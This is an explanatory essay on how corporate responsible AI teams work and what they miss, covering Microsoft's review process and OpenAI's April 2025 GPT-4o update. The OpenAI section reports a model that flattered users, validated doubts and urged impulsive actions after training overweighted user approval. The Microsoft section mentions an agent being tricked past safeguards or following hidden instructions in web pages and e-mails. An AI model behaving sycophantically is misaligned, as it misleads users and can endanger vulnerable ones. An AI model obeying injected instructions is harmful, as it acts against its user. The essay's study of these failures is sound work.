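# Responsible AI teams inside companies: what they can and cannot catch once language models are in use

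## What a responsible AI team does, and what is known about its work

A responsible AI team works to find, reduce and report harms from the AI that its company builds or uses. These harms range from a hiring program that marks down women to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The team may be called AI ethics, AI governance, or trust and safety, and in a start-up one director with other duties may do all of its work. Large language models have made this work much wider. These programs learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and generate new text in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, as do many of the writing and search assistants in office software.

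Suppose an employee in a purchasing department asks a chatbot whether a supplier's contract allows early cancellation, and gets a fluent but wrong answer. She may notice the mistake if she opens the contract, or her manager may notice it weeks later when the supplier sends a bill. The responsible AI team normally doesn't see this kind of everyday use as it happens. It could have anticipated the mistake only in a general way, by testing in advance how reliably the chatbot reads contracts. *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models in professional work, gives reasons why such use is hard to observe even for researchers who look for it. Each user gets an individual output, the services are proprietary, and people in some professions regard relying on a language model as lazy or unethical, which gives employees a motive to keep quiet about it.

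### The four tasks

Job advertisements give a fair picture of what companies want from these staff. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They sorted the work into seven occupations. Technical researchers, who study matters such as fairness, privacy and the explanation of a model's outputs, had the most postings (24), followed by researchers in law, philosophy and social science (14), data scientists (10) and engineers (8). Managers, directors and policy analysts made up much of the rest. The postings were in English and came from North America and Europe. They record what recruiters asked for, which may differ from the work the people they hired actually did.

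Most of these duties come under four tasks. The team writes rules, with directors turning the company's published principles into internal policy and policy analysts working out what the law requires. It carries out pre-release review, the tests and approvals that a system passes before users get it. It teaches colleagues in other departments to recognise and deal with problems. It also handles problems after release. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes some of this work at or around a single e-commerce platform. A senior programme manager there owned the protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and her teams tested several AI products in parallel. A compliance lead ran safety tests before release and followed up the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. Another compliance lead graded the severity of failures against company policy,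 but only after somebody had reported them.

What a responsible AI team can do depends largely on whether its company develops or deploys the model. A developer trains a model and offers it to others, while a deployer uses a model, usually another firm's, in its own work or products. In the purchasing example, the developer's team could have changed or delayed the model, but it has never seen the supplier's contract. The deployer's team can get the contract and train the employee, but it cannot retrain the model. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) also found, through interviews with practitioners, that developers of general-purpose models may have no access to the user data their customers hold, and that those customers have little insight into how the developer designed the model. When a deployer's service goes wrong, each company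 may therefore have only part of the evidence.

"Pushing back" is a common phrase in this field for two different activities, release objections and answer checking. A release objection is a staff member's argument that a model or product should not be launched as it stands. In answer checking, a user tests a model's answer, including by arguing with the model about it. Release objections go to managers, come up a few times in the life of a product and can damage the objector's standing. Answer checking comes up in every conversation and needs nobody's permission, though it takes time and some knowledge of the subject. A company whose staff are excellent at release objections may still have a purchasing department that never checks a model's answers against the contract.

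### Three ways past the team

A problem can reach users without the team seeing it because the team has no test for it, because it arises only in everyday use, or because the product group never consulted the team. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a director at a large technology company who had never asked his employer's fairness team for advice. "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products," he said, adding that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. But his point about team size is fair, since a few dozen people cannot inspect everything that a firm with a hundred thousand employees launches, and someone has to choose what they look at.

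A problem can also reach users because the team knew about it and accepted it. Reviewers may know that a chatbot gets some share of contract questions wrong and consider this tolerable because the screen shows a warning and the tool saves time. This is not necessarily negligent, since every release carries some risk. But the reviewers may judge poorly, or share assumptions that the public does not.

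Finally, the team may be able to object but not decide, so a product can be released even when the team is right about a danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the safety policies that large developers publish, quotes OpenAI's framework as an example. Under that framework, the internal safety group makes recommendations, and "the CEO or a person designated by them" makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept. Some arrangement like this is hard to avoid, because companies have to settle disagreements, and the assessors gave OpenAI fairly good marks for writing down who decides.

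A harmful product can reach the market because nobody noticed the problem, because reviewers accepted it, or because managers overruled an objection. These failures look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. If nobody noticed the problem, the company needs better tests, closer monitoring or people with different knowledge. If reviewers accepted it, the standard was wrong or the wrong people applied it. If managers overruled an objection, more testing would not have helped, and the company needs to look at the team's authority and its reporting line, the chain of managers it answers to and who set its budget.

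Some cases fall between problems a team fails to see and problems on which it is overruled. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show a concrete link between the platform and real-world harm, strong enough to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. His team suspected a problem but could not prove it to the standard that managers set, and the default was to carry on. Whether this counts as failing to see the problem or being overruled depends on how reasonable that standard was.

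### From individual advocates to dedicated posts

Early objections often came from employees whose jobs had nothing to do with reviewing AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) recounts the best-known episode, in which some 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. By August, staff were protesting again, over a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Two of them wrote anonymously to colleagues, warning that protests by individuals "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

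Companies did hire specialists, but for some years many of them relied on persuasion, much as the protesters had. Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google Research, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff. They called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because their job titles did not give them the support they needed, so they had to win it. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers make a better product. Another found out who had influence in a product group before he presented any results. Product groups were mostly friendly, but they often consulted the specialists late, after the model had been trained and the launch date set. The second interviewee eventually left his company. He had foreseen that if a serious issue surfaced near a launch, he would have to tell people to stop it, though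 responsible AI staff are "often not senior enough to be making those decisions".

Deng and colleagues give the fullest account of what has changed since. They read 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with industry practitioners. The earlier studies describe developers who came across bias by accident, or who tested for it only after a public embarrassment. In studies from 2023 onwards, companies have dedicated posts such as responsible AI engineer or AI ethics specialist, and fairness testing has become routine in some firms. Practitioners more often record user-reported failures in internal databases, and some staff are rated partly on the quality of this documentation. Developers who in 2020 or 2021 had never heard of the public toolkits for measuring bias were adapting them to their own products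 a few years later. Some companies now bring in users and outside experts such as clinicians, although they usually involve users only after the main features are settled.

Much of the evidence for this improvement comes from comparing one group of interviewees with a different group some years later, and the later group may simply include more people from companies that take the subject seriously. Better evidence comes from a study by Vaast, cited by Deng and colleagues, in which the same 26 practitioners gave interviews in 2020 and again in 2023. They also saw a shift towards treating AI ethics as important. There is very little research, however, on whether this shift has led to fewer harmful products.

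### What still gets in the way

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and launching products. This complaint is as common in 2025 as in 2019. Teams are short of staff and work to timetables set by product groups, so practitioners in several studies could check for bias only superficially when they had wanted to check thoroughly. Start-ups do worse than large firms. The arguments that persuade management to fund the work tend to be commercial or based on current or expected legal duties.

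Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers in which practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, lack the necessary expertise. In a 2020 study they describe, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away model behaviour that should have made them suspicious. More than 100 papers report that the available guidelines and tools are too general to help with a particular product. Most of the toolkits date from when AI mainly sorted and scored, and they measure whether a model's decisions differ between groups of people, so they would not catch the wrong answer about the supplier's contract. Practitioners who work on chatbots told researchers that such toolkits are little use for judging an invented fact or an emotionally manipulative reply.

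These totals are impressive, but they need careful interpretation. A paper counts towards the 120 if it reports the problem, whether five interviewees raised it or fifty. Of the papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap, while only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees are largely people who do this work or care about it, and few employees tell researchers that their own department is overfunded. Product directors might describe the same companies differently, as did the one who had no need of a fairness team. Still, so many researchers, in different countries and years, would hardly have heard the same complaint if it had no basis. Interviews cannot establish how much harm the low priority causes, or how much a better-funded team would prevent.

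Interviews with staff also reveal only the obstructions they know of, such as a missing budget, an impatient manager or a recommendation that went nowhere. Problems that nobody on the team noticed will not come up. Interview evidence therefore covers overruled objections much better than unnoticed problems, which may well be the larger group when language models are in everyday use.

The reviewers have a stake in the field. Five of the nine worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a large responsible AI programme. All nine had published papers that met the review's inclusion criteria, and they began their search with 45 papers they already knew. Their central finding is unflattering to the industry, which is somewhat reassuring, but where they work may still have affected what they chose to study and their access to companies. The review's geographic coverage is also narrow, and only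 nine of the studies included participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for American participation (130 of the 161 papers in one passage, 38 per cent in another).

The most important reservation for language models, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the studies concern older, predictive systems. It is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that build large generative models. They single out the frontier laboratories, which develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the pace and the stakes there may produce different pressures. These laboratories move quickly and compete hard, which ought to make the priority problem worse, but they also employ many people who joined because they worry about the technology, which could ease it. The 161 studies do not show which effect is stronger.

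### Is there a gap between principle and practice?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a preprint dated November 2026, that people work out what a principle requires only when they meet a particular dataset or user, and that their profession and employer shape what they recognise as an ethical question at all. They think the usual summary of this literature, that companies have good principles and fail to put them into practice, frames the problem wrongly. They say it assumes that the principles are clear at the outset, that something goes wrong on the way to the product, and that more awareness, more compliance or better systems would fix it.

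One interview study covered fourteen people who build or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field is committed to the same cause, yet they still disagreed about what responsible conduct meant. That makes the field a good choice, because the disagreement is harder to blame on the profit motive than it would be at a technology company. The maker of a chatbot that advises people who may be exploited saw privacy as a matter of physical safety, so the chatbot has no user accounts and includes a button for leaving quickly. An investigator who worked with dark-web data held that a claim to privacy no longer holds where people are being exploited. Another interviewee, who also worked on investigations, had almost nothing to say when asked whether indicators based on nationality could lead to racial profiling. As far as the interviewers could tell, he was not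 hiding a view or defending a trade-off, and the question had no place in how he understood his work.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel list the points at which a concern can get lost. People may fail to notice it, let another aim outweigh it, lack the resources or authority to act, or hand the responsibility to somebody else. One developer, for example, held that ethics was a matter for whoever applies the technology. This list is close to the division into unseen, accepted and overruled, but it also includes the case where a team deals with a problem properly and the solution does not last. Several of the tools fell out of use after the staff who maintained them left.

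Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot overturn a review of 161 studies, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not claim that they can. They did not study responsible AI teams inside ordinary companies, and they relied on what people told them rather than watching them work. The two accounts are also less opposed than they look. If managers overrule a team, the staff know what the principle requires but cannot act on it, so "gap" is a reasonable word. The argument is strongest for problems that nobody sees. In those cases, giving the team more power and hiring more people with the same training may produce firmer decisions about the same familiar dangers. Bringing in people who know the affected users would help more, provided that what they say can change the design.

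### What the public gets to see

It is hard to judge these teams from public evidence because their failures are more likely to become public than their successes. When a chatbot does something harmful, journalists write about it, and documents may leak or come out in court, but if a reviewer stops the same behaviour in a test, the company corrects it and there is nothing to report. In one of the anti-trafficking projects, the developers of a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs, which frontline practitioners wanted because many workers have similar names. The team weighed the benefit against the danger to the workers and decided against it. Someone who examines the finished tool cannot tell that the team ever considered photographs.

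Confidentiality also limits what is known. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals for their 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. Staff with the most serious stories may have been the least free to tell them, though the same agreements also keep people from describing problems they caught in time. Companies publish toolkits, principles and accounts of problems they have solved, and this material tends to present their work favorably.

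A commonly used figure, from a survey of algorithm auditors that Ali and colleagues cite, is that 80 per cent had made recommendations that were not implemented. This does not show how often recommendations are ignored, because an auditor whose clients followed ninety-nine recommendations and ignored one would be among the 80 per cent. Judging how well a team performs would require a count of all the problems it faced, including those it prevented and those nobody has noticed yet, and no company publishes one. Deng and colleagues point out that AI development also lacks the structured incident reviews that other safety-critical industries use to learn from their failures, so even well-known failures seldom lead to an account of what the team knew before the launch.

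## Microsoft: a central office with specialists in product teams

Microsoft trains models, builds products on its own models and on those of other companies, and gives many of the same tools to its employees. It has published a report on its responsible AI programme every year since 2024, most recently the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft writes these reports partly to win customers' trust. They explain in detail who holds which post but include much less about disagreements and failures.

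### The office and the people around it

The Office of Responsible AI leads the writing of internal policy, advises teams on legal requirements and runs the review of high-risk uses. It cannot inspect every product, so people in the product groups do much of the daily work. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, each division has a corporate vice president who is accountable for compliance, a division lead who runs the process, and "champions" with expertise in responsible AI who help their colleagues apply the rules.

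The vice presidents also sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. A committee of the board of directors receives regular reports and gives guidance. The council is senior enough to make a division act. But its members come from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, and Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so the people who consider an objection to a launch may have products of their own to release.

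The AI Red Team tests systems before release and works independently of the groups that build them. It carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. It concentrates on the riskiest models and products, while product groups run their own attacks on the rest, using the team's tools and advice.

All these people work from the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that dates from 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite it in the past year. Some of its requirements now apply to every model, platform or application, and others apply only in particular situations, such as when a product can act on a user's behalf. A new policy on sensitive interactions requires teams to prevent chatbots from behaving like people and to help users avoid emotional entanglement with them.

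The rewritten Standard also has a chapter on applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and deploys itself. A team that deploys one must assess how people will use and misuse it, then record the remaining risk and the reason for going ahead. These records would let an outsider distinguish risks that reviewers accepted from risks that nobody noticed, but Microsoft keeps them in its internal files.

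Microsoft requires every employee to take an annual course on business conduct that includes responsible AI. It reported a completion rate of 99 per cent in 2024, 2025 and 2026, though this doesn't measure how much staff remember. The optional training is more specialised. For example, more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on how attackers might exploit AI agents. Microsoft has also revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, so employees can raise objections outside their own chain of managers.

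### Copilot Cowork, from assessment to release

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent in Microsoft's office software. A user describes a task in ordinary language and Cowork carries it out, for instance by sending e-mails with attachments or arranging meetings. Microsoft offered it through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

Generative AI products normally enter the review process when an employee answers a few factual questions in a central tool, which then assigns requirements based on the answers. A mistaken answer could lead to a risky product getting too light a review, and Microsoft has added quality checks to the process. Cowork qualified for a closer review, which Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses, because it can act on its user's behalf.

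The Sensitive Uses team and the red team identified the main dangers. A user might trick Cowork into ignoring its safeguards, or Cowork might follow instructions hidden in a web page or e-mail. It might also generate harmful content or make mistakes. The product team then ran its own tests for these dangers and found, in Microsoft's words, "a higher degree of resistance". The company gives no numbers for Cowork and does not say what it compared the results with.

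Cowork's safeguards limit it to data that its user can already access. It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance, and it warns the user about suspected hidden instructions. It also asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. If the purchasing employee asks Cowork to read the supplier's contract and send a cancellation notice if the terms allow it, she has already given that permission. If Cowork misreads the contract, the notice could reach the supplier before she has seen it.

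In its account of Cowork, Microsoft names nobody who could have stopped the release, but its descriptions of the wider process partly show who can stop one. At the outset, the Office of Responsible AI defines a list of restricted uses, some of which the company does not allow at all. During testing, a product group can hold back its own work. For example, the group behind a customer-service agent on Microsoft's website halts deployment if automated test results fall below a set standard. The Sensitive Uses team can impose requirements, which lets it delay a release as long as somebody enforces them.

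Before launch, senior experts check the tests and safeguards and can add their own requirements. When they find gaps, they work with product teams and leaders to "agree on further mitigations and next steps", according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). This describes a negotiation but not who decides if the two sides cannot agree. The vice presidents or the council seem most likely to decide.

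### The review of sensitive uses

Employees must report a project to the Sensitive Uses team if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples are systems that prioritise access to health care, safety alarms in industrial workplaces, and cameras with image recognition in public spaces. The criteria are broad, but the review still depends on an employee foreseeing the danger and reporting it.

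Microsoft classes some other foreseeable uses as "unsupported". Its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in which AI developers describe how they manage risk, defines these as uses for which the company did not design or evaluate the system, or which it advises customers to avoid. Microsoft's impact assessments prompt product teams to think about such uses in advance. A customer can ignore advice to avoid a use, and its employees may never see that advice.

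Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one case through the process. An employee submitted three proposed uses of face recognition: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. A champion worked with the central office to establish the facts and assess the effects on individuals and society, then looked to similar past cases for guidance. If there is no such guidance, or the case needs more expertise, the champion takes it to a working group of specialists. One of the better arguments for a central office is that a product group that handles a face recognition case once in ten years would have no record of earlier decisions to consult.

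The number of cases has grown steadily.

| Period | Sensitive Uses cases | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | about 600 | no breakdown |
| 2023 | 300 | nearly 70 per cent generative AI |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | about 550 | 77 per cent generative AI in 2024 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 450 | more than 30 per cent AI agents and similar tools; nearly 30 per cent custom systems for customers |

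Microsoft gives the figures for 2023 and for the year to June 2026. The other two are approximate because they are differences between its rounded running totals. Many more generative AI products and features go through the ordinary pre-release review. There were more than 1,300 such cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, or about ten per working day.

In the published case studies, the reviewers change products rather than reject them. Before Microsoft released a voice feature for its Copilot chatbot, the product team added a mechanism that blocks any voice too different from the ones on offer, to stop the chatbot from mimicking a real person. In tests of Phi-4, a family of small models, the audio version inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27 per cent of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do so cut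 this to 0.4 per cent. Customers would have had little chance of catching these problems themselves.

Reviewers can also foresee some of the mistakes ordinary users make. The team behind Copilot Health, a service that answers personal medical questions, expected people to leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to something more serious. The team therefore designed the service to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped test it before a limited release in May 2026. But people ask Microsoft's consumer products over 50 million health questions a day, and no panel of clinicians can anticipate every detail they will leave out.

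Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. The yearly totals do not show how many applications it has declined.

### What the figures leave out

The totals count every case equally, whatever the outcome. A case in which reviewers asked for a six-month delay and managers overruled them would add one to the total, as would a case in which everybody agreed from the start. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often reviewers objected, how often they won, or how many requirements product groups negotiated away. The totals may be rising because Microsoft is becoming more careful, or only because it is releasing more AI.

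It is equally hard to learn what users encountered after release. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. By the end of its public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Microsoft presents this as a sign of quality, and it may be one, since practising radiologists had also checked the drafts for invented or missing findings. But the acceptance rate also includes any wrong drafts that tired radiologists approved.

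The incident figures have a similar weakness. Microsoft reported that all of its AI incidents in 2024 involved people trying to misuse a product or get round its security, and that none resulted from a malfunction or from benign use. This is probably because the company's methods find attacks more easily than they find wrong answers, rather than because a year of ordinary use caused no incidents. Microsoft learns of possible incidents through automated detection, a portal for security researchers and reports from employees. Customers can also send feedback, but the purchasing employee would first have to notice the mistake about the contract, and she would probably complain to her manager rather than to Microsoft.

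A group at Microsoft Research found that common ways of scoring red-team attacks, and of using one model to grade another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing this, because its own reviews rely heavily on automated grading.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested Microsoft's image generator, Designer, by trying to make it illustrate false political stories. Of the 275 images, 12 per cent contained problematic content. After engineers improved the safeguards, Microsoft re-entered the prompts that had caused trouble and found problems in only 3.6 per cent of the images. This shows that the engineers had fixed most of the failures they knew about, but new prompts would have been a better test of whether Designer had become safer in general.

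### The end of the ethics and society team

Microsoft has both added and cut specialists. In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the technology newsletter Platformer that the company had laid off its entire ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped designers and engineers work out what Microsoft's principles meant for particular products. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI.

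Microsoft replied that it remained committed to developing AI responsibly. It said that over the previous six years it had added people, both in product teams and in the central office, who were accountable for putting its principles into practice.

Later figures are consistent with this reply. Microsoft's wider community of responsible AI staff grew from 350 members to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. But a membership count does not show how much time each member gives to the work, or whether anyone took over the laid-off team's duties. A company can have a central office that writes good rules, and champions who help colleagues follow them, but nobody whose job is to ask early in the design about harms the rules do not mention. The layoff came as Microsoft was putting language models into many of its products, when such questions were especially common.

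### Central teams, shared responsibility and review boards

Companies can give responsible AI work to one central team, spread it across departments, or set up a board to review particular systems. Microsoft combines elements of all three.

A central team can notice problems that involve more than one product. Microsoft found that attackers often exploit differences between the safety systems of different AI services, which no single product group is well placed to notice. When the company confirms a fault in one service, it also opens cases for other services that use similar models. A central team can also apply the same standard to every product group, and it can say no more easily when the group's manager does not set the team's budget. However, it learns about a product mostly from the forms that the product group fills in, and it has less time for each product as the number of products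 grows.

Staff in the departments know their products and users much better than the central office does. When Microsoft's business customers wanted to switch off web search in their office assistant without losing other features, they told the product teams, who added the control in November 2024. Specialists who sit with the engineers can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change, but they usually report to someone with a launch date to meet. There can also be problems that no department takes responsibility for, as might happen at the e-commerce platform described earlier, where different people tested products and graded failures.

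A board can bring together people who would not normally work on the same product, such as a clinician, a lawyer and a statistician. The most detailed evidence on how such boards work is a few years old. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners between July and September 2023. Eight worked at organisations with such a board: four in health, two in finance, one in government and one in technology.

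The boards differed in what they reviewed. Both finance boards examined every model, with more scrutiny for the riskier ones, and two of the health boards also reviewed everything. The technology company's board only read documentation, and one health board looked at a system only when its developers asked. The boards also differed in power. The finance boards had to reach a consensus before they approved a model, and three of the health boards could decide by majority, by unanimous vote or through their co-chairs. The other three boards, including the technology company's, had no power to make decisions.

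Interviewees thought boards worked best when they fitted into the organisation's existing review procedures and had the support of senior leaders. Finance had an advantage because it already employed model risk officers, whose jobs included board work. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee had trouble getting reviews on time because the volunteers' main jobs came first. Interviewees saw the conflict between responsible AI and profit as the greatest obstacle, much as in the larger body of interviews that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

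Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but their evidence is mostly the opinions of people who took part in the process or favoured it. Four of the eight boards had no settled measure of success. One health board sensibly counted the problems it caught before deployment. One of the finance boards relied on the absence of public failures, a test that a board could pass while missing every problem, as long as the problems stayed hidden.

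The study is also of limited help with language models, since only three of the 17 interviewees discussed using generative AI in their work. A bank's board can examine a model that scores loan applications because the bank knows what the model is for. A general chatbot is harder to review because it has no fixed purpose, and users will find new uses for it after the board's review.

More recent evidence, mainly Microsoft's own figures, suggests that any board would now struggle with the number of cases. A committee that meets once a month could not consider ten new cases every working day. Microsoft sorts most cases automatically and applies standard requirements to them, reserving its specialists for those that look most dangerous. Which cases the specialists examine therefore depends on how product teams answer a short questionnaire, often before anyone outside the company has used the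 product.

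## OpenAI's April 2025 update: testers had doubts and the model was launched

In April 2025, some experienced testers at OpenAI thought something was wrong with a ChatGPT update they tried before its release. The company launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

Most of what is known about the decision to launch comes from two accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, describes the company's own review in unusual detail. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

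The fault in the update was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy also makes answers harder to check. If the purchasing employee disputes the chatbot's reading of the supplier's contract, a sycophantic model may agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so its agreement is not evidence that she is right.

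### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving some users a new version and others the old one, and compared their reactions. One version, which staff called HH, stood out.

OpenAI released HH over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

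Staff monitored user feedback and internal data over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model gets before each conversation, to quickly reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, said the restored version, known as GG and dating from late March, had "more balanced behavior". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It therefore withdrew the version that users were mocking and kept a less sycophantic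 one, which still had the problem, as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

### How the flattery got into the model

To make an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on examples of good responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the company uses and how much weight it gives each one.

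The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account does not give the weights, but invented numbers show how training can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one. Suppose a user proposes a poor business plan. A frank response scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 80 per cent of the total and user approval the rest, the frank response scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If the primary signal's share drops to 50 per cent,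 the flattering response scores higher, by 7 to 6.

The other changes concerned fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, consistent with OpenAI's, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. If the combination was the cause, only the review of the finished model, and not the separate tests, could have revealed the problem.

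### What each stage of the review could detect

The review began with offline evaluations, in which staff run fixed sets of prompts through a model without live users. OpenAI used them to measure maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. HH's results generally looked good, including on behaviour, but none of the tests in the release process specifically measured sycophancy.

Sycophancy was already a known problem and not especially hard to measure. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

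In expert testing, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to a new model at length. They can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, so this stage offered the best chance of catching what was wrong with HH. But the method is imprecise, and a designer trying out a model at work is in a very different position from a lonely user who talks to it every night for a month. The designers were experts in how a chatbot should sound, and the team that ran the check had helped make ChatGPT warm and empathetic. A psychiatrist might have had different concerns about the same over-enthusiastic replies.

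A bad result on the safety evaluations could block the launch until staff resolved it. These evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as people seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested how the model answered questions about suicide and health. It used tests for deception and hallucinations (invented facts) more to track progress than to block a launch. These tests were poorly suited to showing how the model would respond to someone without malicious intent who wanted praise for a bad idea. OpenAI reserved its more demanding examinations, such as red-teaming, for frontier models and risky new features, and it had expected HH to be "a fairly subtle update".

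In the A/B test, users preferred the new version's responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back daily. A version that annoyed people or wasted their time would probably have done badly, but the test could not show whether people liked the model because it was useful or because it praised them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs ratings to the training, so the model learned to win their approval. The company then chose this version from several candidates partly because users approved of it, and treated that approval as evidence that it was ready.

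The two accounts differ on the order of events. OpenAI lists the A/B test last, after the safety checks, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the vibe check after the A/B test. If the journalists are right, the testers were criticising a version that users had already preferred, which would not have helped them persuade anyone.

### Two accounts of the objection

OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. It says some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

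Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific complaint from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which handled the check. A member said the team had found HH "off", and the article explains that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true. Over-the-top language is a matter of tone and style, and a team can discuss sycophancy on Slack without recording it in formal test results. The journalists mention the Slack channel before they describe the launch, but they give no date for the channel. OpenAI also had a reason to prefer the milder version, since it is easier for a company to admit that it missed a hint than that it dismissed a warning. The employees spoke months later, when the company faced lawsuits over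 users' deaths, and they may have remembered their concerns as clearer than they were. Still, several of them gave compatible accounts, and OpenAI says that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It seems likely that some people on the team had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch.

Neither account shows that the team asked the company to hold the update back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, says the team warned against the release, which is a stronger claim than the Times made. Managers can more easily set aside a comment that a model feels wrong than an argument that it should not be launched.

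OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because users had responded well. The company has since said this was the wrong call. People had noticed the flattery, but whoever made the decision gave more weight to the numbers on user response.

In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were a possible sign of danger to vulnerable users, but there is no sign that anyone connected them with the testers' unease about HH. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, and it says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was not a primary focus at the time.

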